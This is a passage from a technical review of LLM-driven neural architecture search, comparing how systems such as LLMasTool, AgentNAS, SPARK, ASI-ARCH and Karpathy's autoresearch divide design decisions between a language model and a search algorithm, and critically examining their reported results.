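Training for one epoch favors networks that learn quickly. Researchers usually design networks for much longer training, so an LLM's knowledge of their designs could mislead it. For example, one search started from MobileViT, a small network with attention, but the best network it found had no attention modules left, because attention learns slowly. That search reached only 31.17%, while the one that started from MobileNetV3 reached 40.78%, so the starting network can matter more than anything the ablations changed.

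Yoshimura and colleagues therefore repeated part of the comparison with 100 epochs of training. The starting network scored 73.00%, code generation reached 74.96%, and the full system reached 81.72%. The gap between the two searches shrank from 12.2 points after one epoch to 6.8, but there was also less room for improvement. The full system made 27% fewer errors than code generation, compared with 17% fewer after one epoch, so short training does not explain its whole advantage.

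However, this check compares two searches that differ in how they represent a network, how they edit it and who plans the edit. It includes no version in which the LLM plans the tree edits, and none without the "mini." prompts. The specific claim that giving the LLM fewer decisions helps therefore rests on results from one-epoch training.

### How much the human-made modules contribute

The module database had a larger effect than any change in responsibility. When the search could use only MobileNetV3's own modules and PyTorch's basic ones, accuracy fell from 40.78% to 33.21%.

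The winning CIFAR-100 network is built mostly from ready-made parts. Of its 30 layers, 13 are BasicBlocks from ResNet and 11 are MBConvBlocks from a model called TinyViT. Only one layer is a composite that the search put together itself. (The paper prints the same network as its CIFAR-10 winner, complete with an output layer for 100 classes. This is probably a slip, because the weights add up to about 1.45 million, the size given for the CIFAR-100 winner, while the CIFAR-10 winner should have 1.21 million. The tree shown in the previous section is therefore probably the CIFAR-100 network.)

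Work on other problems also suggests that the search space can matter more than the search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simply sampling programs from an LLM matched or beat purpose-built evolutionary systems on the same budget, and that changing the search space improved the results of both.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a study of quantum error-correcting codes, compared its LLM-guided search with an ordinary genetic algorithm that used the same representation. The genetic algorithm scored 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the LLM-guided search scored 704 after 213,000. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the score measured only how much information the codes could hold. The LLM-guided search was also meant to improve error correction, which it judged using estimates that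 turned out to be too optimistic.

The database cannot explain the swap results, because every version had the same modules to choose from. But it does limit what a random choice can return. A random draw from LLMasTool's database is working code that a person wrote, often a block from a successful network. Random choice may do well only because people have already removed most of the bad options. Finding out would require repeating the swap test with basic modules alone, where the LLM's judgement might matter much more.

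### What the LLM still decides

Even in the best version, the LLM does a large share of the work. It sets hyperparameters, designs composite modules and repairs networks after deletions. It also writes out the whole tree in every "repeat previous" edit, and these edits produce roughly 30 to 40 of every 100 networks. The full system also still uses prompts that give the LLM more freedom. It chooses the prompt category uniformly at random half the time, so "rely" should come up at least one time in six. The experiments support mixing LLM and random choices, but they do not test the full system with "mini." prompts alone.

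They also do not show how much the LLM adds when it sets hyperparameters. A simple rule might do nearly as well by keeping each module's default values and changing only the channel numbers that have to match. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It compared methods for tuning models of tabular data on equal budgets, and the LLM's early lead came from a good default configuration, which a conventional search could use just as well.

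### What a frontier model might change

All three Qwen3 models are small and open, so the results may reflect weak reasoning more than a strong prior. In an ablation that points to weak reasoning, giving the 8-billion-parameter model a record of earlier edits raised accuracy only from 33.44% to 33.45%, so it apparently gained nothing from seeing what had worked. A model that could learn from the record might stop returning to unproductive places, and random choice would then lose much of its advantage.

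The evidence is mixed on whether a better LLM helps. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, had LLMs improve the training of a small language model. When the LLM could edit the code freely, the final error fell from 0.9910 with a Qwen3.5 model of 0.8 billion weights to 0.9814 with one of 27 billion and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. When it could only choose values for 14 fixed settings, the two Qwen models did almost equally badly, and the larger one did worse than random search. For architecture search, Jeong (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, reports that a different division of labour between LLM and algorithm remained effective across three LLMs of different capability.

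A frontier model would be most likely to improve on LLMasTool's numbers in code generation, because the 8-billion-weight model had trouble writing good networks. The 28.62% result for code generation is therefore weak evidence about what a fully agentic search could achieve today.

The swap test would reveal more about the prior. An experimenter could run its four versions with a frontier model, several times each and with longer training, and record which positions and modules the LLM picks. If random choice still did better by several points, weak reasoning would be an unlikely cause, and the record would show whether the LLM was favouring well-known modules or just the same positions. If the LLM's choices matched or beat random ones, the original result would mostly apply to small models. The frontier model might also lead for the first 20 or 30 networks and then fall behind, as the prior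 explanation predicts. The best division of decisions would then change during a search, with the LLM choosing more at the start and the algorithm taking over later.

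## Other ways to divide architecture design between a model and an algorithm

LLMasTool divides each edit between an LLM and an algorithm. Other systems have the LLM design the parts and an algorithm combine them, or let the LLM change only one region of the code at a time. Comparing these systems helps explain why an LLM with fewer choices would find better networks, a question that LLMasTool's ablations left open.

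### Systems from 2023 to 2025

Much of the later work follows the pattern set by EvoPrompting (2023), in which an LLM rewrites network code and an evolutionary algorithm selects which programs become parents. EvoPrompting also tunes the LLM during the search by training a short string of numbers that goes in front of the prompt.

LLMatic (2024) still uses an LLM to write new code but changes how the algorithm selects networks. It uses quality-diversity optimisation, which sorts networks into many kinds and keeps the best of each, so an unusual design can survive even if designs of other kinds score better.

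NADER, which appeared at a conference in 2025, added recent papers as a source of ideas. Its agents read these papers for material beyond what the LLM learned in training, but they still decide how to use it. They also reflect on the results of their changes.

### AgentNAS: the LLM makes the parts and an algorithm combines them

Jeong and two co-authors at UNIST in South Korea built AgentNAS, which hands the search to an algorithm after the LLM has designed a good network. The LLM first runs code to explore the data, then proposes networks and their training settings in batches of up to eight. The system trains each network for 30% of its planned epochs and puts the score on a leaderboard. The LLM summarises what worked and proposes the next batch. After at most 160 candidates, the system trains the best eight in full, and the one that scores best on validation data becomes the seed for the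 algorithm's search.

The LLM then turns the seed into a frame with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. Most slots cover a whole stage of the network. Others sit between stages and do nothing unless the search adds something there, such as a normalisation step. Every module has to run in its slot, and the LLM gets up to ten attempts to repair one that fails. With 20 slots and eight modules for each, there are 8²⁰ possible networks, or about 10¹⁸.

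A conventional evolutionary algorithm does the rest. It keeps a population of 16 networks, picks a good one, changes one or two of its slots, trains the result and drops the oldest network. It has its own budget of 160 candidates.

In the main run on Spherical, a task with images projected onto a sphere, the LLM's seed had an error of 45.08%. The algorithm replaced the modules in two stages, added normalisation and a different activation function near the start, and reduced the error to 38.71%. This run was one of the best of ten, and the average gain was smaller.

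| Task | Mean error of the LLM's seed | After the algorithm's search |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.42% | 45.21% |
| CIFARTile, counting the kinds of object in four tiled pictures | 10.34% | 9.09% |
| Chesseract, predicting the result of a chess endgame | 36.59% | 34.59% |
| NinaPro, recognising hand gestures from muscle signals | 8.10% | 8.21% |
| Language, recognising the language of encoded words | 1.64% | 2.10% |
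| Darcy Flow, predicting fluid flow (relative error) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 |

The gains on the first three tasks are statistically significant, while the other three tasks show no gain. On NinaPro and Language, the algorithm improved the validation score but not the test score, so it probably overfit the validation data.

The LLM contributed more than the algorithm. Its seeds alone beat the best published result on 10 of 17 tasks, and the full system beat it on 11. The team also tried starting from a standard published network and had the LLM build slots around it. After 160 candidates, the algorithm reached 21.99% error on CIFARTile, while the LLM reached 11.20% by designing whole networks on the same budget.

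The choice of search algorithm mattered little. Random search did better than evolution on three of the six tasks in the table. On CIFARTile, it reached 11.28% error with 160 candidates from the LLM's slots, but got no lower than 69.10% with 1,000 candidates from einspace, a search space based on a general grammar. LLMasTool's results also depended heavily on its module database, but people wrote those modules, whereas here the LLM wrote the alternatives.

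The team tested three Claude models of different strength: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. When an LLM's proposals stopped improving, the team either let it continue or switched to the algorithm. Switching gave a better network for several combinations of task and model, but not all.

The current version of the paper adds GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. All five LLMs designed competitive seeds, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to build a usable set of slots. Qwen wrote defective modules for Language, and the algorithm's search raised the error from 2.44% to 52.88%. Some of Haiku's slots for Darcy Flow repeatedly failed the system's checks. Writing as many as 160 modules that all fit together seems harder for an LLM than writing one good network.

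### SPARK: editing one region at a time

*Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARK, which leaves most decisions to the LLM but limits how much code each edit can change. The paper tests it mainly on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, that a network must learn to imitate. The scores measure accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training, such as larger problems.

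SPARK divides the network's code into two regions. "Operator" defines the modules, and "action" determines how data passes through them. In each cycle, an evolutionary program called OpenEvolve picks a parent network. The LLM chooses one region, writes a short instruction for improving it and then writes the patch. When writing the instruction, the LLM considers whether recent candidates have stopped improving and why recent edits failed.

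A program then compares the old and new code line by line and rejects the edit if anything outside the chosen region has changed. It also checks that the network runs and that its data shapes fit. In one example, the LLM chose "action" and left the modules unchanged. Its patch made the network ignore messages between unconnected points in a graph and changed how the network combined the remaining messages.

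The search used only the depth-first-search task, in which an algorithm follows each path through a graph as far as it can before turning back. SPARK raised accuracy from 46.78% to 83.74% with 57 candidates. EvoPrompting reported 68.14% in a setting with 1,600 candidates. SPARK's reported 28.1-fold gain in sample efficiency is 1,600 divided by 57.

The EvoPrompting result comes from its original paper rather than from a new run with the same LLM, so this ratio does not measure the benefit of editing one region at a time. The count of 57 is also doubtful because it equals the number of attempted edits. Only about 50–60% of SPARK's edits passed the checks, so the system may have trained closer to 30 networks. OpenEvolve is a better comparison. It used the same LLM without SPARK's restrictions and reached 32.54% in 100 attempts.

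The team then trained the winning design on all 30 tasks. Its average accuracy was 83.91%, compared with 80.89% for EvoPrompting and 75.98% for the starting network, and it beat EvoPrompting on 19 tasks. But on breadth-first search, accuracy fell from the starting network's 99.7% to 70.6%, so a change that helps with one algorithm can greatly reduce accuracy on another.

A further test on depth-first search, with Qwen-Plus as the LLM, separated the restriction from the choice of region.

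| Who chooses the region | Written instruction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, whole program open | No | 39.43 |
| Always "action" | No | 41.67 |
| Always "operator" | No | 46.31 |
| Random | No | 50.27 |
| LLM | No | 65.93 |
| Random | Yes | 57.84 |
| LLM | Yes | 80.50 |

In SPARK, the LLM's choice beat a random one by 15.7 points without the instruction and 22.7 points with it. In LLMasTool's swap test, a random place beat the LLM's choice. SPARK's LLM was probably much stronger, and it chose between only two regions, not dozens of layers.

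Even so, the size of the gap is surprising, because a random choice between two regions should match the LLM's about half the time. The unrestricted search also finished below the starting network. That should not happen in a search that keeps its best design, unless the score excludes the starting network or varies a lot between training runs. The table gives a single score for each version, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

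### An LLM that writes whole networks and sees its last five attempts

*Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) leaves nearly all the design decisions to the LLM. The LLM receives the best network so far and some suggestions, and writes a complete new network. A program checks that the new network runs, trains it for one epoch and keeps it as the new best if it beats the previous one.

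In a second role, the same LLM then diagnoses the result and writes the next suggestions, without any algorithm that proposes or combines anything. It works from a memory of the last five attempts, each recorded as a problem, a suggested change and an outcome. This memory includes crashes, unlike LLMasTool's history.

| LLM | Attempts per task | Ran on CIFAR-10 | Best CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ran on CIFAR-100 | Ran on ImageNette |
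|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2,000 | 76.0% | 69.2% | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | 18.8% | 71.5% | 53.2% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5, a larger model | 100 | 91.0% | 62.0% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

All three LLMs improved on their first working network, which for DeepSeek-Coder scored 28.2% on CIFAR-10. A search of 2,000 attempts took about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card. But on ImageNette, which has larger images, every DeepSeek-Coder attempt after the first 30 failed, so storing those crashes in memory did not help it recover.

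Gu and colleagues compare the best of up to 2,000 networks with the first one. This comparison would favour the search even if the LLM learned nothing. A fairer one would let the LLM write the same number of networks independently. They also ran DeepSeek-Coder without the memory, and that search stagnated, although it once reached about 66% on CIFAR-10, only three percentage points below the full system.

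### Why restricting the LLM might help

One possible reason is that LLMs often write code that doesn't run. SPARK roughly doubled the share of edits that passed its checks, from 25–30% with OpenEvolve to 50–60%. This fits a calculation by Liu and colleagues. If an edit to one region works with probability p, an edit to two regions works with probability about p², and 0.55² is about 0.30.

But SPARK's gain comes only partly from producing working code. Choosing the region at random limits each edit just as much, yet accuracy reached only 50.27%. In the feedback-memory experiments, Qwen2.5 had the most crashes on CIFAR-10 and still found the best network. A search can tolerate many crashes because each one uses little compute.

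Better information may also help the LLM more than restrictions do. *GraphIR* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, let the LLM edit the whole program but gave it a map of the modules, their input and output formats, and how they connect. The search reached 94.68% on the depth-first search task, and the winning design averaged 89.21% over the 30 tasks, both well above SPARK's results. The two systems apparently used different LLMs, so the map may not account for the whole difference.

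Another possible reason is that the LLM's ideas are narrow. LLMasTool's random swaps are the best evidence for this, but AgentNAS's algorithm improved some seeds using only modules that the LLM had written. In those cases, the LLM had already produced the parts but had not found the best combination.

An algorithm also cannot correct narrow ideas if the LLM supplies all the options. For Darcy Flow, all three Claude models proposed the same family of network. Sonnet's alternatives for the main layers all kept the same basic operation, and the algorithm found no improvement. Opus included a lighter operation, and the network improved when the algorithm chose it.

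Jeong's team also found a case where prior knowledge may have narrowed the search. On the chess task, AgentNAS had an error of 31.39% when the LLM was not told what the data represented and 35.34% when it was. In the logs, the LLM that was told skipped much of its exploration and went straight to designs associated with chess. These were single runs on a task where results vary by about three points, so chance could explain the gap. On AddNIST, which involves adding three handwritten digits, telling the LLM about the task reduced the error from 2.42% to 0.88%.

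The remaining explanation is credit assignment, or working out which earlier decision caused a better or worse result. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of this. The LLM can change anything in the network, while an algorithm chooses which earlier design to build on. The algorithm rates each design by the best-scoring fraction of the group containing that design and its descendants, so a few poor descendants do not rule it out.

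| How the search chooses what to build on | Mean CIFAR-10 accuracy over three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, each network is a fresh design | 96.71 |
| Always the best new variant | 96.77 |
| Average score of all descendants | 96.32 |
| Best-scoring fraction of descendants | 97.25 |

Every version used the same LLM and 100 iterations per run. Each of the three EvoTreeNAD runs beat the best run of every alternative, without restricting what the LLM could write. Always building on the best new variant was hardly better than starting from scratch each time, so repeated editing helps little if the search continues from the wrong design.

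EvoTreeNAD assigns credit to whole designs, whereas SPARK's restriction could make it easier to judge a single edit. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem of judging individual edits, in tasks such as path planning and strategy games. An LLM proposes several separate edits, and an algorithm tests combinations and keeps the best subset, so one harmful edit does not hide the benefit of the others.

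Making edits as small as possible can make the result worse, though. AgentNAS normally groups closely linked operations into a block before making slots. On CIFARTile, the search with this step cut error from the seed's 11.20% to 8.48%, but the search without it ended at 14.78%.

SPARK's edits were both narrower and more likely to run, so its results do not separate the effect of easier credit assignment from the effect of more working code. Comparing SPARK with unrestricted editing after each has trained the same number of networks would help to separate the two. Credit assignment seems the most likely of the three problems to persist with better LLMs. A stronger model should write fewer broken programs, but it would still have to judge what worked from a limited number of noisy training results.

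### Evidence from stronger models

No study from late 2026 seems to have repeated LLMasTool's swap test or SPARK's region test with a frontier model. The closest is *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote search spaces of networks for tabular data. A conventional search algorithm then picked networks from those spaces. Each agent wrote its search space five times, and every version improved on the original space across 45 datasets. Stronger models therefore seem able to do reliably what Haiku and Qwen sometimes failed to do in AgentNAS, at least for this simpler kind of network. The experiment did not test whether the agents would have done better by choosing the final networks themselves.

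*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (November 2026) compares a fixed architecture with a free one on a different problem, in which LLMs program small networks to play games. Claude Opus 5.5's networks averaged 6% success on new levels with a fixed architecture and 13% when it could choose its own (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1 to 16 points). More freedom helped, but the LLM was turning known rules into a network, whereas architecture search requires discovering which designs train well.

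## ASI-ARCH: a system that runs the whole architecture search itself

In ASI-ARCH, LLMs make almost every decision that LLMasTool leaves to an algorithm, and they do the rest of the research too. They propose a design, write and debug the code, run the training and analyse the result, then use the analysis to propose the next design. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 state-of-the-art designs for linear attention, a cheaper form of the attention in most language models. The best designs probably predict text better than the one the search started from, but they score only slightly higher on test questions and run more slowly.

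The July 2025 version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, presented ASI-ARCH as artificial superintelligence for AI research and claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery. The abstract of the October 2026 revision makes neither claim. The revision reports 105 designs instead of 106 and tests the best five with 1.3 billion weights, up from 340 million.

### How one experiment works

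Standard attention compares each token with every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so computation grows only in proportion to the length, but the memory cannot hold everything.

The search starts from DeltaNet, a 2024 design that checks what its memory already predicts for a token and stores only a correction. The paper also compares its results with Gated DeltaNet, which adds learned forgetting, and with Mamba2, a model from a related family.

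In each cycle, an LLM acting as the researcher receives five records of earlier experiments, drawn from a pool of the 50 best designs. Each record contains the reasoning behind the design, its code, its results and an analysis. The LLM writes a complete new attention layer and explains the idea behind it. If the idea is too close to earlier ones, the system asks for a fundamentally different approach.

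Another LLM then checks the code for faults that would invalidate the experiment. One such fault is letting the layer use future tokens, because the model could then copy the next word instead of predicting it. The engineer module trains the network, and if the program crashes, the error log goes back to the LLM so it can fix the code.

The analyst module compares a design's training logs and scores with those of closely related designs, as a rough substitute for an ablation. It also describes the design's weaknesses, and the system uses that description to search a "cognition base" of human knowledge. An LLM built this base by extracting one to three entries from each of nearly 100 papers on linear attention. Each entry describes a problem and a method that addressed it. The system adds the matching entries to the record for later designers to read.

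The pool stays fixed for the first 200 experiments to encourage variety, then changes only once every 50 new designs.

### How the system scores a design

A design's score combines its improvement over DeltaNet in training loss, its improvement on benchmark tests, and a rating from an LLM judge. The two improvements first pass through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is steep near zero and flattens further out. A design that is already well ahead on either measure therefore gains little by improving it further.

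The system also discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it must be using information from future tokens. This is a sensible guard against a common bug, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

The judge rates designs from 1 to 10 on novelty, complexity and efficiency, with DeltaNet set at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so even a far more original design could not score higher than Gated DeltaNet.

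Most of the compute went into two rounds of training, each of which used about 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Stage | Weights | Training text | Designs trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 400 | 105 called state of the art |
| Final test, 2025 version | 340 million | 15 billion tokens | 5 | Best gained 1.97 points |
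| Final test, 2026 revision | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | Best gained 0.97 points |

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports the same results for the 1.3-billion-weight models but lists 100 billion tokens of training text. This larger figure is more plausible, because another group's Gated DeltaNet of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens, predicts text about equally well. The follow-up also reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it does not describe a second run of the search.

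According to *ASI-Evolve*, the 105 "state of the art" designs are those that beat DeltaNet in the verification stage. They generally beat Gated DeltaNet at that size too. But three quarters of all the designs in the first stage had already beaten DeltaNet, so beating it is a fairly modest standard for "state of the art".

### How large the gains are

The final results for the 1.3-billion-weight models include perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and accuracy on 14 tests. The search had used eight of these tests to score designs, and the other six were new.

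| Design | Perplexity on WikiText | Eight tests used in the search (%) | Six new tests (%) | All 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 16.65 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 16.05 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
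| PathGateFusionNet | 16.18 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 16.26 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The abstract claims that the best design improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does, with gains of 0.97 and 0.34 points. Small changes in the scores can shift this ratio a lot because the smaller gain is close to zero. In the 2025 version's final test, the best design gained 1.97 points and Mamba2 gained 1.30, a ratio of 1.5. About half of the 1.97 points came from a single test of yes/no questions, on which DeltaNet scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

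The human designs' scores indicate roughly how noisy the averages are. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.78 points in the 2025 test and lost to it by 0.58 in the larger one. Since the gap between two well-known designs can shift by 1.4 points between tests, a lead of 0.97 is weak evidence. Among the five new designs, PathGateFusionNet fell from first to fourth.

FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search but by only 0.25 on the six new ones, which suggests that the search partly selected designs that happened to suit its own tests. HierGateNet's gains were more even, at 0.83 and 0.66 points.

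Perplexity is better evidence of a real improvement than a score on a few hundred questions, because it averages over a very large number of predictions and is usually much less noisy. All five designs had lower perplexity on WikiText than all three human designs at both sizes, though HierGateNet's margin over Mamba2 was only 0.01 in the larger test.

However, the comparison does not hold computing time equal. The revised paper reports that the new designs run more slowly and need more memory than DeltaNet, although linear attention is meant to save both time and memory. *ASI-Evolve* acknowledges that the search cannot guarantee designs as fast as the best human ones, since the LLMs write the attention mechanism but not the specialised GPU code that makes it fast. Because DeltaNet is faster, it could have trained on more text in the same time, which might have narrowed the gap.

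### Whether small-scale results carry over to larger models

ASI-ARCH relies on the scores of small networks to choose which designs are worth training at a larger size. The paper lists the successful designs with their scores at 20 million and 340 million weights, so readers can check whether the scores at the smaller size predict those at the larger one.

| Design | Lead over Gated DeltaNet at 20 million weights | Lead at 340 million |
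|---|---|---|
| HyenaMAFR, best at the small size | 4.09 points | 1.28 points |
| OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, best at the larger size | 0.43 points | 2.48 points |

These two designs are typical. Designs that led by more than 2.3 points at the small size led by an average of about 1.4 at the larger one, roughly the average for the whole list. So among designs that passed both stages, the small-scale test scores predicted almost nothing about scores at the larger size. One likely reason is that each test of the small networks used only 500 questions. With accuracy near 37%, an average over seven such tests has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than most differences between the designs.

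Loss at the small size predicted loss at the larger size somewhat better. Designs with a loss below 4.35 at the small size averaged about 3.42 at the larger one, while those above 4.48 averaged about 3.45. The list leaves out the designs that failed, so the small tests may still have helped reject bad ideas.

Even a real difference in loss can depend on how the networks are trained. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), an ETH Zurich course project, trained DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at almost the same scale as ASI-ARCH's verification stage. With AdamW, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, Gated DeltaNet's loss was 0.083 lower than DeltaNet's. With Muon, a newer method, the gap shrank to 0.004. Most of ASI-ARCH's designs beat Gated DeltaNet by less than 0.08 at that scale, so a similar change of training method might erase much of their advantage.

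*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures even in larger tests, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. The researchers instead used synthetic tasks that isolate single abilities, such as depth of reasoning. These tasks led to Canon layers, which mix each token's representation with those of its neighbours. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that the predictions from the synthetic tasks largely held for models with up to eight billion weights and a trillion training tokens. Small experiments can therefore predict the results of large ones, but the choice of task seems to matter a great deal.

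The same work found that linear models with average scores as good as a standard Transformer's could not reliably retrieve information from a text of only 500 tokens. A fixed-size memory should struggle most with retrieval. ASI-ARCH's 14 tests are mainly common-sense and reading questions, and none directly measures retrieval from a long text, so the search offered little reward for fixing this weakness.

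*ArchSpace* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, which trains a new design and its baseline at five compute budgets to see whether the whole trend improves, and then trains both with a billion weights on 160 billion tokens. ASI-ARCH also used several sizes, but a design only had to be ahead at the size tested in each stage, so one whose lead shrank steadily as models grew could pass every stage.

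### Where the designs came from

Xu's team had an LLM trace each component of each design to one of three sources: the human papers, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or the LLM's own ideas.

| Designs | Human papers | Own experiments | Original ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successful designs | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| All other designs | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that to produce excellent designs, the system must learn from its own experiments as well as reuse human knowledge. That may be right, but the difference is only seven points, and timing could explain it, since later designs had more experiments to draw on and also started from better parents. The classification is uncertain too, because an "original" idea may come from a paper in the LLM's training data. The team did not remove the parts of ASI-ARCH one at a time, citing the compute required.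 In *ASI-Evolve*, it ran such ablations on a geometry puzzle that takes little compute, and human knowledge mainly sped up early progress there.

The five finalists have quite similar designs, all adding learned gates or routers that control how much each token relies on nearby text, distant text or DeltaNet's memory. Gates and convolutions over nearby tokens were already standard parts, and Canon layers, which people designed, use much the same short-range mixing. ASI-ARCH mostly rearranged known ideas, though the combinations may be new.

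The prompts called for "revolutionary" code and suggested ideas from thermodynamics, quantum theory and topology when earlier proposals became repetitive. Physics-inspired mechanisms still appeared rarely, which the team suggests reflects biases in the training literature. LLMasTool's prompts for unusual ideas had a similarly small effect. Yoshimura's team treats familiar designs as a trap, while Xu's team notes that the successful designs used a narrower set of established parts than the rest, and compares this to how human scientists build on proven methods.

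### What people decided in advance

ASI-ARCH ran for 1,773 rounds without people choosing the individual designs, but people had already defined the problem. They chose linear attention, DeltaNet as the starting point, the papers in the cognition base, the training data, the tests, the scoring rule and the compute budget. They also picked the five finalists, partly to represent different approaches. The prompts fixed the layer's interface and class name, and required the text to be processed in chunks. By the ZGCM team's criteria, ASI-ARCH would still be close to L4 for architecture design, because it searched over many rounds within targets people gave it.

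These choices probably contributed a lot to the result. DeltaNet already had a working memory mechanism and fast GPU code, so the LLMs could improve a strong design by adding to it. Xu and colleagues say they chose a single strong baseline to give the search a clear goal and a stable foundation, and they suggest starting from several designs in future work.

### Other systems that run the whole search

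*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, which also uses LLMs to propose, review, implement and test new language-model architectures. Genesys trains designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights and allows fewer models at each larger size. It uses genetic programming to change designs part by part, which raised the share of successfully generated designs by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting. An LLM that runs a whole search may therefore still need the kind of structure that SPARK imposes on single edits.

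No other group seems to have reproduced ASI-ARCH's final comparison or adopted any of its designs. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) cites the system, but starts its search from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer human design, and compares its results only with human designs.

Their search used 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. It ran for only 80 rounds and trained 63 designs of 150 million weights each. It avoided several weaknesses of ASI-ARCH's tests. Slower designs got less training text so that all used the same compute, each design's training steps had to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, and retrieval counted for a third of the score.

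The winning design, CFDN, adds a second memory that supplies the same background information to every query. This memory updates first, and the main memory then corrects whatever error remains. An earlier version updated the main memory first, which improved text prediction but hurt retrieval. An agent with a background in predictive representations noticed this and reversed the order.

| Measure | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million weights | CFDN, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
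|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense accuracy | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Synthetic retrieval accuracy | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

CFDN beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on every measure at the larger size, but its main advantage shifted from retrieval to common sense. Its lead in retrieval shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, while a small deficit in common sense became a lead of 1.9. The search found a good design, but its results did not predict what the design would be good at.

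Another search, run without the profiles, stopped improving after round 22, while the full team found CFDN in round 68. Each version ran only once, so luck may account for part of the difference. But the result fits the idea that agents running the same LLM tend to get stuck on the same ideas, and it suggests that profiles could help while leaving the design decisions to the LLM.

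## Autoresearch: agents that edit a training script, and loops that edit the agent

ASI-ARCH used several LLM roles, a collection of human-written papers and about 20,000 GPU-hours. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released a much smaller system called autoresearch, in which one agent edits one file and tests each edit on one GPU. Other researchers then added a second loop that rewrites the agent or its search method. These loops find improvements, but the evidence that the LLM's judgement is responsible is weaker than some of the papers claim. Checking candidates usually takes far more resources than proposing them.

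### How autoresearch works

Only three files matter, according to Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026). A person writes program.md, which contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The agent edits train.py, which contains a small language model, its training loop and all the settings. The third file, prepare.py, prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent may not touch it. The loop then runs as follows:

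1. The agent reads the script and the results so far.
2. It proposes a change and edits the script.
3. The script trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. If the model's score has improved, the edit stays. Otherwise the old script comes back.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Counting by bytes keeps the score comparable even if an edit changes how the model divides text into tokens. Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent runs about 100 in a night.

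This is hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods, as Qu and Lu point out in *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026). If x is the current script, x′ the edited one and L the score, the rule is

next x = x′ if L(x′) < L(x), otherwise x

A conventional hill climber makes x′ by changing x slightly at random. In autoresearch, an LLM writes x′ after reading the code and the earlier results, so a much larger share of the candidates should be sensible. But the acceptance rule is unchanged and has the same weaknesses as in conventional hill climbing. If a larger model helps only with a lower learning rate, the loop discards the larger model when the agent tries it alone, and finds the combination only if the agent makes both changes in one edit. The rule also compares single training runs, so it can keep a change that scored better by chance.

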